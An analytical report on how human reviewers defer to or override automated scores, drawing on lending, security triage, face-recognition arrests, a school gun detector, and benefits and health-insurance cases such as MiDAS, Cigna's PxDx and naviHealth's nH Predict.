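In another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company, *1 + 1 > 2?* by Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. The evaluators' gender bias also fell.

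### Whether overrides pay

Banks usually judge overrides by their default rate, which can mislead even when the figures are correct. Suppose a van loan earns the bank $1,500 if the borrower repays and loses $8,500 if the borrower defaults. The bank should make the loan if the chance of default is below

$$p^* = \frac{\text{gain if repaid}}{\text{gain if repaid} + \text{loss if default}} = \frac{1{,}500}{1{,}500 + 8{,}500} = 15\%$$

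Suppose that 4% of borrowers with passing scores default, compared with 10% of those whom officers approved despite a failing score. Those low-side overrides still earned the bank an average of $500 each, but a manager could easily take their higher default rate as evidence that the officers had poor judgment.

But the bank can't tell from the profit whether the officers chose well, because it didn't lend to the other applicants with similar failing scores. If 20% of all applicants with such scores would have defaulted, the officers halved the risk by picking the right ones. If only 10% would have, the officers did no better than random selection, and the bank should lower its cutoff and save their time.

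High-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants with passing scores, are even harder to judge. Suppose 12% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, three times the usual rate for passing applicants. The officers were right that these applicants were riskier, but 12% is still below the break-even rate of 15%, so the bank loses an average of $300 in profit per refusal. This loss doesn't appear in the accounts, and the officers may even gain a reputation for prudence.

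This helps explain why older evidence on lenders' discretion is mixed. Costello and colleagues cite one study in which discretion helped predict defaults beyond what public information could, and another in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from other loans. If the borrowers in the second study had failing scores, that result would be a success for discretion, because their loans would have been expected to do worse.

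A bank can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by comparing groups of applicants instead of individual decisions. It could allow overrides for a random half of its applicants, follow the score for the other half, and compare profit per applicant. Wrongful refusals would lower the first group's profit, even though the bank could not identify them. The FDIC manual describes a similar method for managing existing credit card accounts, in which a bank tries a new strategy on some accounts and keeps the old one on the rest.

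Field evidence from life, property and motor insurance is too limited to show how often underwriters override a risk score or whether doing so helps.

### Effort, and what bankers fear

The lending studies so far concern people who departed from a model, openly or not. A score could also lead reviewers to put in less effort. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. At each branch, a committee of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two specialists discussed each application. If they couldn't decide, they sent it to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information, both of which cost the bank money.

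Over four months, eight branches randomly assigned 1,421 applications to three groups as discussion of each one began. The committee saw no score, saw the score from the start, or saw it after making a provisional decision. Committees without a score failed to decide on 11% of applications, and having a score reduced that rate by 4.6 percentage points. Committees with a score also spent about 46 seconds longer on each application, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes, mainly on the applications that took longest anyway.

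Some committees had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score. Among these, about three quarters of the increase in decisions came at that stage, and committees almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards. Seeing the score therefore can't have caused most of the improvement. Paravisini and Schoar think that members worked harder, or felt more confident about committing themselves, because they knew others could soon judge them against the score.

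The committees may have refused to change their minds because the score gave them little new information, rather than out of stubbornness. It used only what the officer had already collected. They also had few occasions to contradict it outright, because it estimated the chance of default without recommending a decision, and committees approved almost every application they decided on, mostly adjusting the size of the loan.

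The trial found no significant effect on defaults, though the design may have hidden one. By the third month, committees were reaching decisions on applications without a score as often as on those with one, apparently because they had learned to work out the score from the file. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with similar ones elsewhere and found that the default rate in the eight was 1.2 percentage points lower during the trial, but this estimate is only weakly significant.

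Four months is not long enough for people to get bored with a new score, and committee members have to explain themselves to each other. In June 2026, Crosman reported in American Banker that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about a different situation, in which "glazed-eyed workers" miss the mistakes of models that are usually right (*Another potential AI problem*, 2026). The article describes what people in the industry fear and does not measure how many mistakes their staff miss.

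The fear is still plausible, and the high override rate in Zhejiang doesn't refute it. Those officers closely reviewed applicants the AI recommended refusing, because the company had hired them to find more borrowers. An officer with a sales target has much less reason to question a recommendation to approve.

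## Evidence from security triage

Security teams use scores to pick a few dangerous events out of a large number of harmless ones. A loan officer usually has a file for every applicant, but a security analyst sees only the events the software flags, most of which turn out to be harmless. The analyst can err by ignoring a true alarm or by acting on a false one.

### Nine attacks among 109 alerts

Suppose a company's network produces 10,000 events in a day, and 10 of them are attacks. Its detector catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless events.

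| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The chance that an alert is real is then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 8\%$$

About 11 of every 12 alerts from this detector are false, despite its apparent accuracy, because harmless events outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time but would stop no attacks. The analyst may also wait a long time to learn of a mistake. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Dismissing alerts therefore becomes a habit, which makes the analyst more likely to dismiss the nine real ones.

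In the earlier formula, β* is the strength of evidence that justifies overriding a score. The odds that an alert is right are 9 to 100, so if missing an attack does as much damage as 1,000 needless investigations, β* is 0.09 × 1,000, or 90. The analyst should therefore dismiss an alert only on evidence at least 90 times as common among false alarms as among real attacks. A record showing that the traffic came from the company's own security scanner would probably be strong enough, but a feeling that the alert looks like yesterday's would not.

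Reading alerts more carefully would not help analysts catch the tenth attack, because the detector missed it. The company could make the detector more sensitive, but if catching that attack meant flagging 5% of harmless events, analysts would have about 510 alerts to read instead of 109.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts who deal with false alarms all day may become slower or less careful, which people in the field call alert fatigue. An often cited case is the 2013 break-in at the US retailer Target. The company's security software raised alerts, but the company did not act on them in time, and thieves took about 40 million card numbers. *CORTEX* uses the case to illustrate how real alerts can be lost in noise.

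It is less clear how much harm the false alarms do from day to day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts found the number of alarms excessive but attributed most of them to benign triggers, meaning legitimate activity that looks like an attack. Interviews can't show how many attacks analysts miss, though. Kokulu and colleagues (2019) argued that false alarms had no significant effect on the operation they examined, which is possible if analysts can recognise most benign triggers in seconds.

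In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's own records, two of which were real. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide which cases were real, using their normal tools but no AI.

Analysts dismissed false alarms in 41 of 48 decisions (85%) and recognised real attacks in 19 of 24 (79%). One of the five missed attacks was a case an analyst left unanswered. A third of the cases were real attacks, far more than in an ordinary shift, so analysts may well miss a larger share of attacks at work.

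Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. For one of the real attacks, some analysts repeated the alert's name or pasted in the system's output, as someone who deferred to the alert might do. But a poor explanation doesn't prove deference, since an experienced analyst may recognise a pattern without being able to describe it in five minutes. One of the weaker answers, "action was prevented, it is OK", is stronger evidence of deference, because the analyst assumed that nothing more needed checking once the software had blocked something.

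Many of the analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. They had not found it in the time they had.

### When AI does the first reading

Software could help analysts by gathering the evidence for them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that researchers built while working inside a security centre. The companion collected evidence from several systems and drafted a report, and the analyst made the final decision. The researchers first used it themselves, until they were comfortable relying on its output to close cases. They then offered it to experienced analysts for four months, telling them to treat its output as support rather than authoritative judgment.

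This arrangement keeps a person in charge of every decision, but that person reads evidence the AI selected. If the AI leaves out a relevant log entry, the analyst will look for it only if they suspect something is missing. Experienced volunteers are probably better at noticing such gaps than the new staff who will later use the tool.

Other systems close alerts without human approval. *CORTEX* describes one called AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions which alerts are harmless, and reports that such systems save a good deal of work while missing few real threats. But if analysts habitually dismissed a certain kind of attack, the software can learn to dismiss it too, and a test that treated their past decisions as correct would count the shared mistake as a success.

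Few studies measure how often analysts accept a wrong AI verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners but leaves running it to future work. A survey with 87 core studies, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still lists tests on realistic data among the field's needs, along with interfaces that strengthen analysts' judgment instead of bypassing it.

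For now, a calculation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a rough idea of the stakes. It models a detector that catches 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless events, followed by analysts who recognise 90% of the real attacks they review.

| Share of alerts that analysts review | Attacks that lead to action | Harmless events that lead to action |
|---|---|---|
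| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Having analysts review every alert removes almost all the false alarms but also loses nearly a tenth of the attacks. Analysts can only dismiss alerts and can't find attacks that the detector missed, so their review can't increase the number of attacks caught. The detector flags 98.4% of attacks and the analysts keep 90% of those, which leaves about 88.6%.

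The figures imply that alerts the analysts have no time to review still lead to action. If those alerts sat in a queue instead, more review would have the opposite effect. In the example of 109 alerts, analysts who had time for only 25 and chose them at random would see about two of the nine attacks. A busy centre therefore depends heavily on how the software ranks its alerts, even if analysts judge each top-ranked alert carefully.

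### Rare targets

The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise 90% of attacks however rare they are, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

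In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people could still tell targets from harmless objects about as well when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. That caution makes sense if every mistake is equally bad, since a doubtful object is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare. But missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless bag. Several attempts to persuade people to report targets on less evidence failed, which is one reason airports show screeners planted threat images among the real bags.

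These results suggest that triage also helps by making attacks much less rare among the items a person has to check. In the network example, attacks make up 0.1% of events but 8% of alerts. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless events, nine of its 19 alerts would be real. Fewer false alarms give an analyst more reason to read each alert, whereas a more accurate score gives a loan officer a reason to check less. The miss rates themselves may not carry over, though, because reading logs differs from scanning pictures.

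### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can also defer, even though they do not get bored, so a company may not avoid the problem by giving the reading to an AI. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code using notes from another program, some of which the researchers had made false.

False reassurance did the most harm. When the notes wrongly stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, some models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than they did with true notes. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Models told that a check was missing often looked for it in the code and found it.

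Reviewers have something specific to check when a system raises an alarm, but a reason to stop looking when it reports no problem. This may also be part of why the NHS mammogram readers did worse with the AI than without it on the cancers it missed, but not on its false alarms.

Liu and Gao found that instructions to the models did not reliably reduce their deference. It worked better to check each of the tool's claims in a separate step and then show the model which ones were false. This raised accuracy by 12 points for one model when the notes were falsely reassuring, though a second model gained less and the difference could have been chance. The models were given each piece of code in isolation, so they had less information than a reviewer with access to the whole program. Still, a company that adds an AI reviewer behind its detector shouldn't count it as an independent check on code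 the detector marks as safe.

### Arrests after a face match

Police who use face recognition have made the opposite mistake, acting on false matches. A detective runs a face search because a case has stalled, and the software supplies a name, whereas an analyst gets 109 alerts without asking for any, and each one adds work.

Base rates make a facial recognition match less reliable than it looks. The St. Louis area's system holds more than 250,000 mug shots. Suppose hypothetically that one innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the suspect to produce a match. A search would then return two or three innocent people on average. If the culprit's picture isn't in the database, every match would be an innocent person.

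The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 US police departments that kept enough detail to show how they used face matches. Fifteen had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. Because this figure counts departments rather than arrests, it doesn't show how often officers skip the checks. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, list 14 people wrongly arrested by US police after false matches. Police often had obvious reasons to doubt the match. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant.

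Officers often checked the match, but in ways that were very unlikely to reveal a mistake. In several cases they compared the two photographs themselves or showed the suspect's picture to a witness. The software had picked that person out of thousands because of the resemblance, so a human who also sees the resemblance adds very little evidence. The radiologists made the same error when they treated the AI's reading of a scan as independent of their own. An alibi or a fingerprint would be much better evidence because it doesn't depend on the person's appearance.

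The case of Christopher Gatlin shows how a match can shape the evidence that comes after it. According to The Washington Post, a transit detective near St. Louis used facial recognition software to search for a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software suggested several people, including Gatlin. Police then showed the victim Gatlin's photograph with five others. The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing of the attack, first pointed to another man, then chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to imagine the men in a stocking cap. When a lawyer later asked, the detective said he did not think this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

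Some of the arrests look like automation bias in the strict sense, but it can be hard to tell which form of it they show. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a face match, although DNA and fingerprints from the robbery pointed to somebody else. The Washington Post writes that police arrested him despite this evidence, which suggests that they disregarded it. Yu and Wessler write that police didn't wait for the results. If so, the officers never consulted the contrary evidence, which is the weak form that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

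Officers can also rely on a face recognition match without knowing it. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed in three Maryland counties while she was in Oklahoma. A stranger on an email list for investigators had run the suspect's picture through face recognition and sent back her name. Yu and Wessler report that the bank's investigator told police in the first county that the match came from software, but told police in the other two only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Police in those two counties had no way to know that they should discount the identification.

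An accurate match can mislead police too. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami after software correctly identified him in a video from a bank. He had gone there to cash a genuine $1,500 cheque. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and nobody checked the time of the transaction.

These cases came to light because the arrests were wrong, and police rarely disclose their use of the software, so nobody can calculate how often officers reject a bad match. Federal investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol used face recognition, then gathered phone-location data and other evidence before securing more than 1,200 convictions. However, some experimental evidence shows deference. The Washington Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when the computer ranked that print first.

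A federal judge in Kentucky has ruled that police can't arrest people on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the Florence detective who arrested him over a bad cheque. Osorio was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated face matches only as leads.

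### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, an AI gun detector made by Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Human reviewers correctly rejected the alert within two minutes, but armed police still came. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes these events in order.

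| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal checked the software's alert before acting on it, according to findings by the state's inspector general for education that were reported by The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, and may honestly have thought it showed a gun. Enlarging the image on a phone could make a user miss the message cancelling the alert, and the principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the grounds. Principals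 received alerts only for their information, but nothing prevented one from acting on an alert that the responsible staff had already rejected.

Omnilert's software routinely raised false alarms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools, fewer than 1% required police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four needed police. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun. Anyone who took that number at face value would have been badly misled, unless alerts with such high scores were far more reliable than the rest.

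Calling the police has its own dangers, even if a principal might reason that a small chance of a shooting justifies it. By the time the report reached the officers, it described a person with a weapon and gave no indication of how doubtful that was. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) relays the students' account that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. According to the students, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," after the search found nothing. The students filed their suit in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

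Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. NewsChannel 5 reports that he alleges the company's system failed to detect the handgun before the gunman fired. If that is right, no reviewer had an alert to accept or reject. A school could set the detector to flag less certain objects, but its staff would then have to review even more false alerts for every real gun.

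## Documented failures in benefits, mortgages and health insurance

A detective with a face match can look for an alibi before making an arrest. In several well-documented failures in benefits, lending and health insurance, staff had far less chance to check the system's output, either because the case never reached them or because their managers penalized disagreement.

Five of these failures are well documented in official inquiries, court filings or first-hand reporting. Unlike experiments, these records can show what managers told reviewers to do. But the cases were documented because something went wrong, so they can't show how often human review fails. They also lack a comparison group of similar decisions made without the software, and some of the harm might have happened anyway.

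### A score without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority had found a year earlier that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

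An unexplained score is hard to reject. If an official knows that a family scored high because it claimed unusually many hours of childcare, a call to the childminder may be enough to check the claim. Without knowing the reason, the official has to search the whole file for errors, and a year of invoices and payments may well contain a small one.

The tax authority read the law as requiring parents who could not account for part of their costs to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share would owe the full €12,000. The highest court for such disputes accepted this reading until October 2019.

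The model was only one of the ways families entered this process. Fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group, without scoring each family. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of the model's accuracy. Even a very accurate model would have referred some honest families to officials who punished small mistakes with ruinous debts.

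In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted unlawfully in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families the same year. A parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws continued to pursue the case, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the next month. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

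### Fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its software, MiDAS, decide most fraud cases on its own between October 2013 and August 2015. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, MiDAS compared the records of employers and claimants, flagged people for possible fraud, and sent them a questionnaire through an online mailbox they might have had no reason to check. They had 10 days to respond before they received a letter charging them with fraud. After another 30 days for appeals, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

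The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reopened the cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts from the first review, which covered cases the software had decided alone. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim counts for cases in which staff had some involvement.

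| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The agency's final count, that August, was somewhat lower, at 85% for software alone and 44% with staff. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the difference does not show that staff caught about half of the errors. They may have worked on cases with better evidence, such as those in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire.

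The reasons for the reversals are better evidence about the staff than the rates are. In 72% of the second group's reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a roofer earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if the roofer earned $600 every week, including the seven weeks of unemployment. An employee who applied this method carefully would have confirmed the false finding.

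Without those cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,920 of the 14,454 findings, or 13%. Another 15% of the reversals, roughly 1,000 cases, happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A more persistent employee might have prevented these errors, though nobody has published how much time the staff had.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was innocent. When wage averaging was the problem, the agency dropped the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. The number of people wrongly accused is also uncertain. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts it at about 40,000, but in 2017 the agency used that figure for everyone in the cases under review, including people whose fraud findings it later confirmed.

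The agency also had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings too closely. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. After the first review of past findings, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that US Representative Sander Levin was calling for a review of the rest. The state eventually settled the claimants' lawsuit for $20 million, almost nine years after the first claimants should have had an answer.

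### A wrong fee inside a mortgage tool

When borrowers fell behind on their mortgages, Wells Fargo used an automated tool to work out whether they qualified for a loan modification, such as a lower monthly payment. The tool overstated the attorneys' fees used in this calculation, so it rejected some borrowers who should have qualified.

The bank corrected the error in October 2015, more than five years after it began, but did not tell investors about it until August 2018. It then said that about 625 customers had wrongly missed out on a loan modification and about 400 of them had lost their homes. Three months later, after a wider review found related errors, it raised these figures to about 870 and 545.

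Employees who reviewed a rejected application could have confirmed the borrower's income and debts without finding anything wrong. They would have had to check the fee itself, and nothing in one borrower's file would have suggested doing so. Wells Fargo's disclosures don't describe anyone with the job of recalculating it. The bank could have found the problem by testing the tool on a few applications with known answers, which is a job for the people responsible for the model rather than for a loan officer. (Bank supervisors call the danger of such mistakes model risk.)

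Borrowers who had lost their homes settled a class action with Wells Fargo for $18.5 million in 2020, and a second settlement of $12 million covered borrowers who had missed out on a modification but kept their homes. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. That finding covered other failings besides the fee error, so it doesn't show that this tool alone harmed thousands of borrowers.

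### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, employed doctors to review claims but gave them almost nothing to review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated its PxDx system using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared claims with the list, and any that didn't match went to a medical director, a doctor who signed the refusal. PxDx sorted claims into categories rather than scoring them, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm".

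Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in that time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

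Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. Each medical director received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who wanted to disagree with a refusal would first have had to find and read the patient's file, while colleagues processed thousands of claims.

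Cigna's reasons were financial. Processing an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these claims were worth, so the company had paid them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that patients would have a bad experience and might pay more themselves, but it added the test.

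Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

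Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the design of PxDx, defended it as an inexpensive way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about most of them. If so, the list decided those claims, and a doctor's signature gave patients the false impression that somebody had considered their case.

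Patients in California sued Cigna in 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. By August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. According to that filing, the patients planned to ask in October for permission to represent a wider class, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The allegations remain unproven.

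### Targets for agreeing with a prediction

Staff at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, knew their patients much better than Cigna's doctors did. NaviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's own health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Case managers follow the patient's progress, and medical directors review whether the plan should keep paying.

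The news outlet STAT obtained documents about how closely staff had to follow these estimates. According to an Ars Technica report preserved in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Those who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

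STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1% as an overall target, which would leave some room for individual patients. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 850 days in all. A 1% margin allows 8.5 extra days across the group. If two patients each need five more days than predicted, the manager exceeds the limit unless another patient leaves earlier than predicted. The 3% target would have allowed 25.5 extra days.

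Medical directors also used the prediction. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. Two days before the insurer refused to keep paying, a medical director cited her predicted stay of 16.6 days and said she had recovered enough for coverage to end. The director also referred to Medicare's coverage criteria, so the record doesn't show whether the prediction determined the decision.

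UnitedHealth denies using the tool in this way. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's Payer Issues that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Optum's statement could be literally true even if STAT's account is right. A doctor might apply Medicare's criteria to every case, while case managers with a target to meet influence when each case is reviewed and what goes into the notes about the patient's progress.

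Denial rates are weaker evidence than they first appear. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to a 2024 Senate investigation reported by Becker's Hospital Review. But the company was automating several parts of the process at the time. UnitedHealth has also given evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide this kind of care.

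A comparison by government inspectors provides somewhat stronger evidence. According to AHCA/NCAL, a trade group for nursing homes, the inspectors found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for nursing home admission, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the figures cover admissions, while the reported targets were for length of stay.

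Senator Blumenthal (2025), who led the Senate inquiry, wrote that its report documented ways in which workers "may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations". His wording is more cautious than STAT's.

Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both figures are correct, the 90% rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The number of people harmed is unknown.

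A judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. Its plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and on its internal oversight of nH Predict (*Order*, 2026). These documents could show whether the targets existed as STAT described them.

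In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied most of the allegations. The court had not yet certified a class. A timetable from May set deadlines of the end of December 2026 for requesting certification and December 2027 for being ready for trial, but the court has since extended an earlier deadline in that timetable and asked for proposals on the others.

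### Laws that require a doctor

The US has no general counterpart to Europe's law on automated decisions, so states have written rules specifically for health insurers. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the review, but that software can't rely solely on data about groups of patients.

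Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly", and Nebraska prohibits using AI as the only basis for one. Maryland's law resembles California's. Arizona's law addresses deference most directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

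These laws would forbid a system like MiDAS, in which software issued refusals on its own. They do less to stop a doctor from signing refusals without thinking. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's medical directors were refusing 50 claims in ten seconds, and the directors' signatures met that requirement on paper. Arizona's rule plainly prohibits signing this way, but a regulator would still need evidence of how the doctor reached each decision. Time records would reveal reviews as short as 1.2 seconds, but they would be less useful against a doctor who opens each file for four minutes and always agrees with the software.

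State laws also leave out many of the people in these cases. They generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, whose coverage decisions fall under federal rules, or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) said in 2024 that software may assist with Medicare Advantage coverage decisions, but each decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. Blumenthal notes that CMS later proposed extra safeguards on AI and dropped them from its final rule in April 2025.

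### Medicare's own pilot

CMS is testing AI in traditional Medicare, the government-run program, which had rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including some steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Six technology companies use AI to help handle the requests.

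Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every refusal. But the companies' pay depends on the requests that do not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this penalty matters only if patients appeal. If a company earns $50 per refusal and wrongly refuses 100 patients, and five of them appeal and win, in line with the appeal rate Cigna expected, the company gives up $250 and keeps $4,750. The company also decides how many cases its clinicians should review in a day, and a careful review that ends in approval costs more and earns nothing.

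Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported in June that doctors and patients were calling the Medicare trial "horrendous" and complaining of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants stricter limits on such systems, sued for the government's records and published roughly 1,000 pages in September. According to Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. A second batch in October included letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned.

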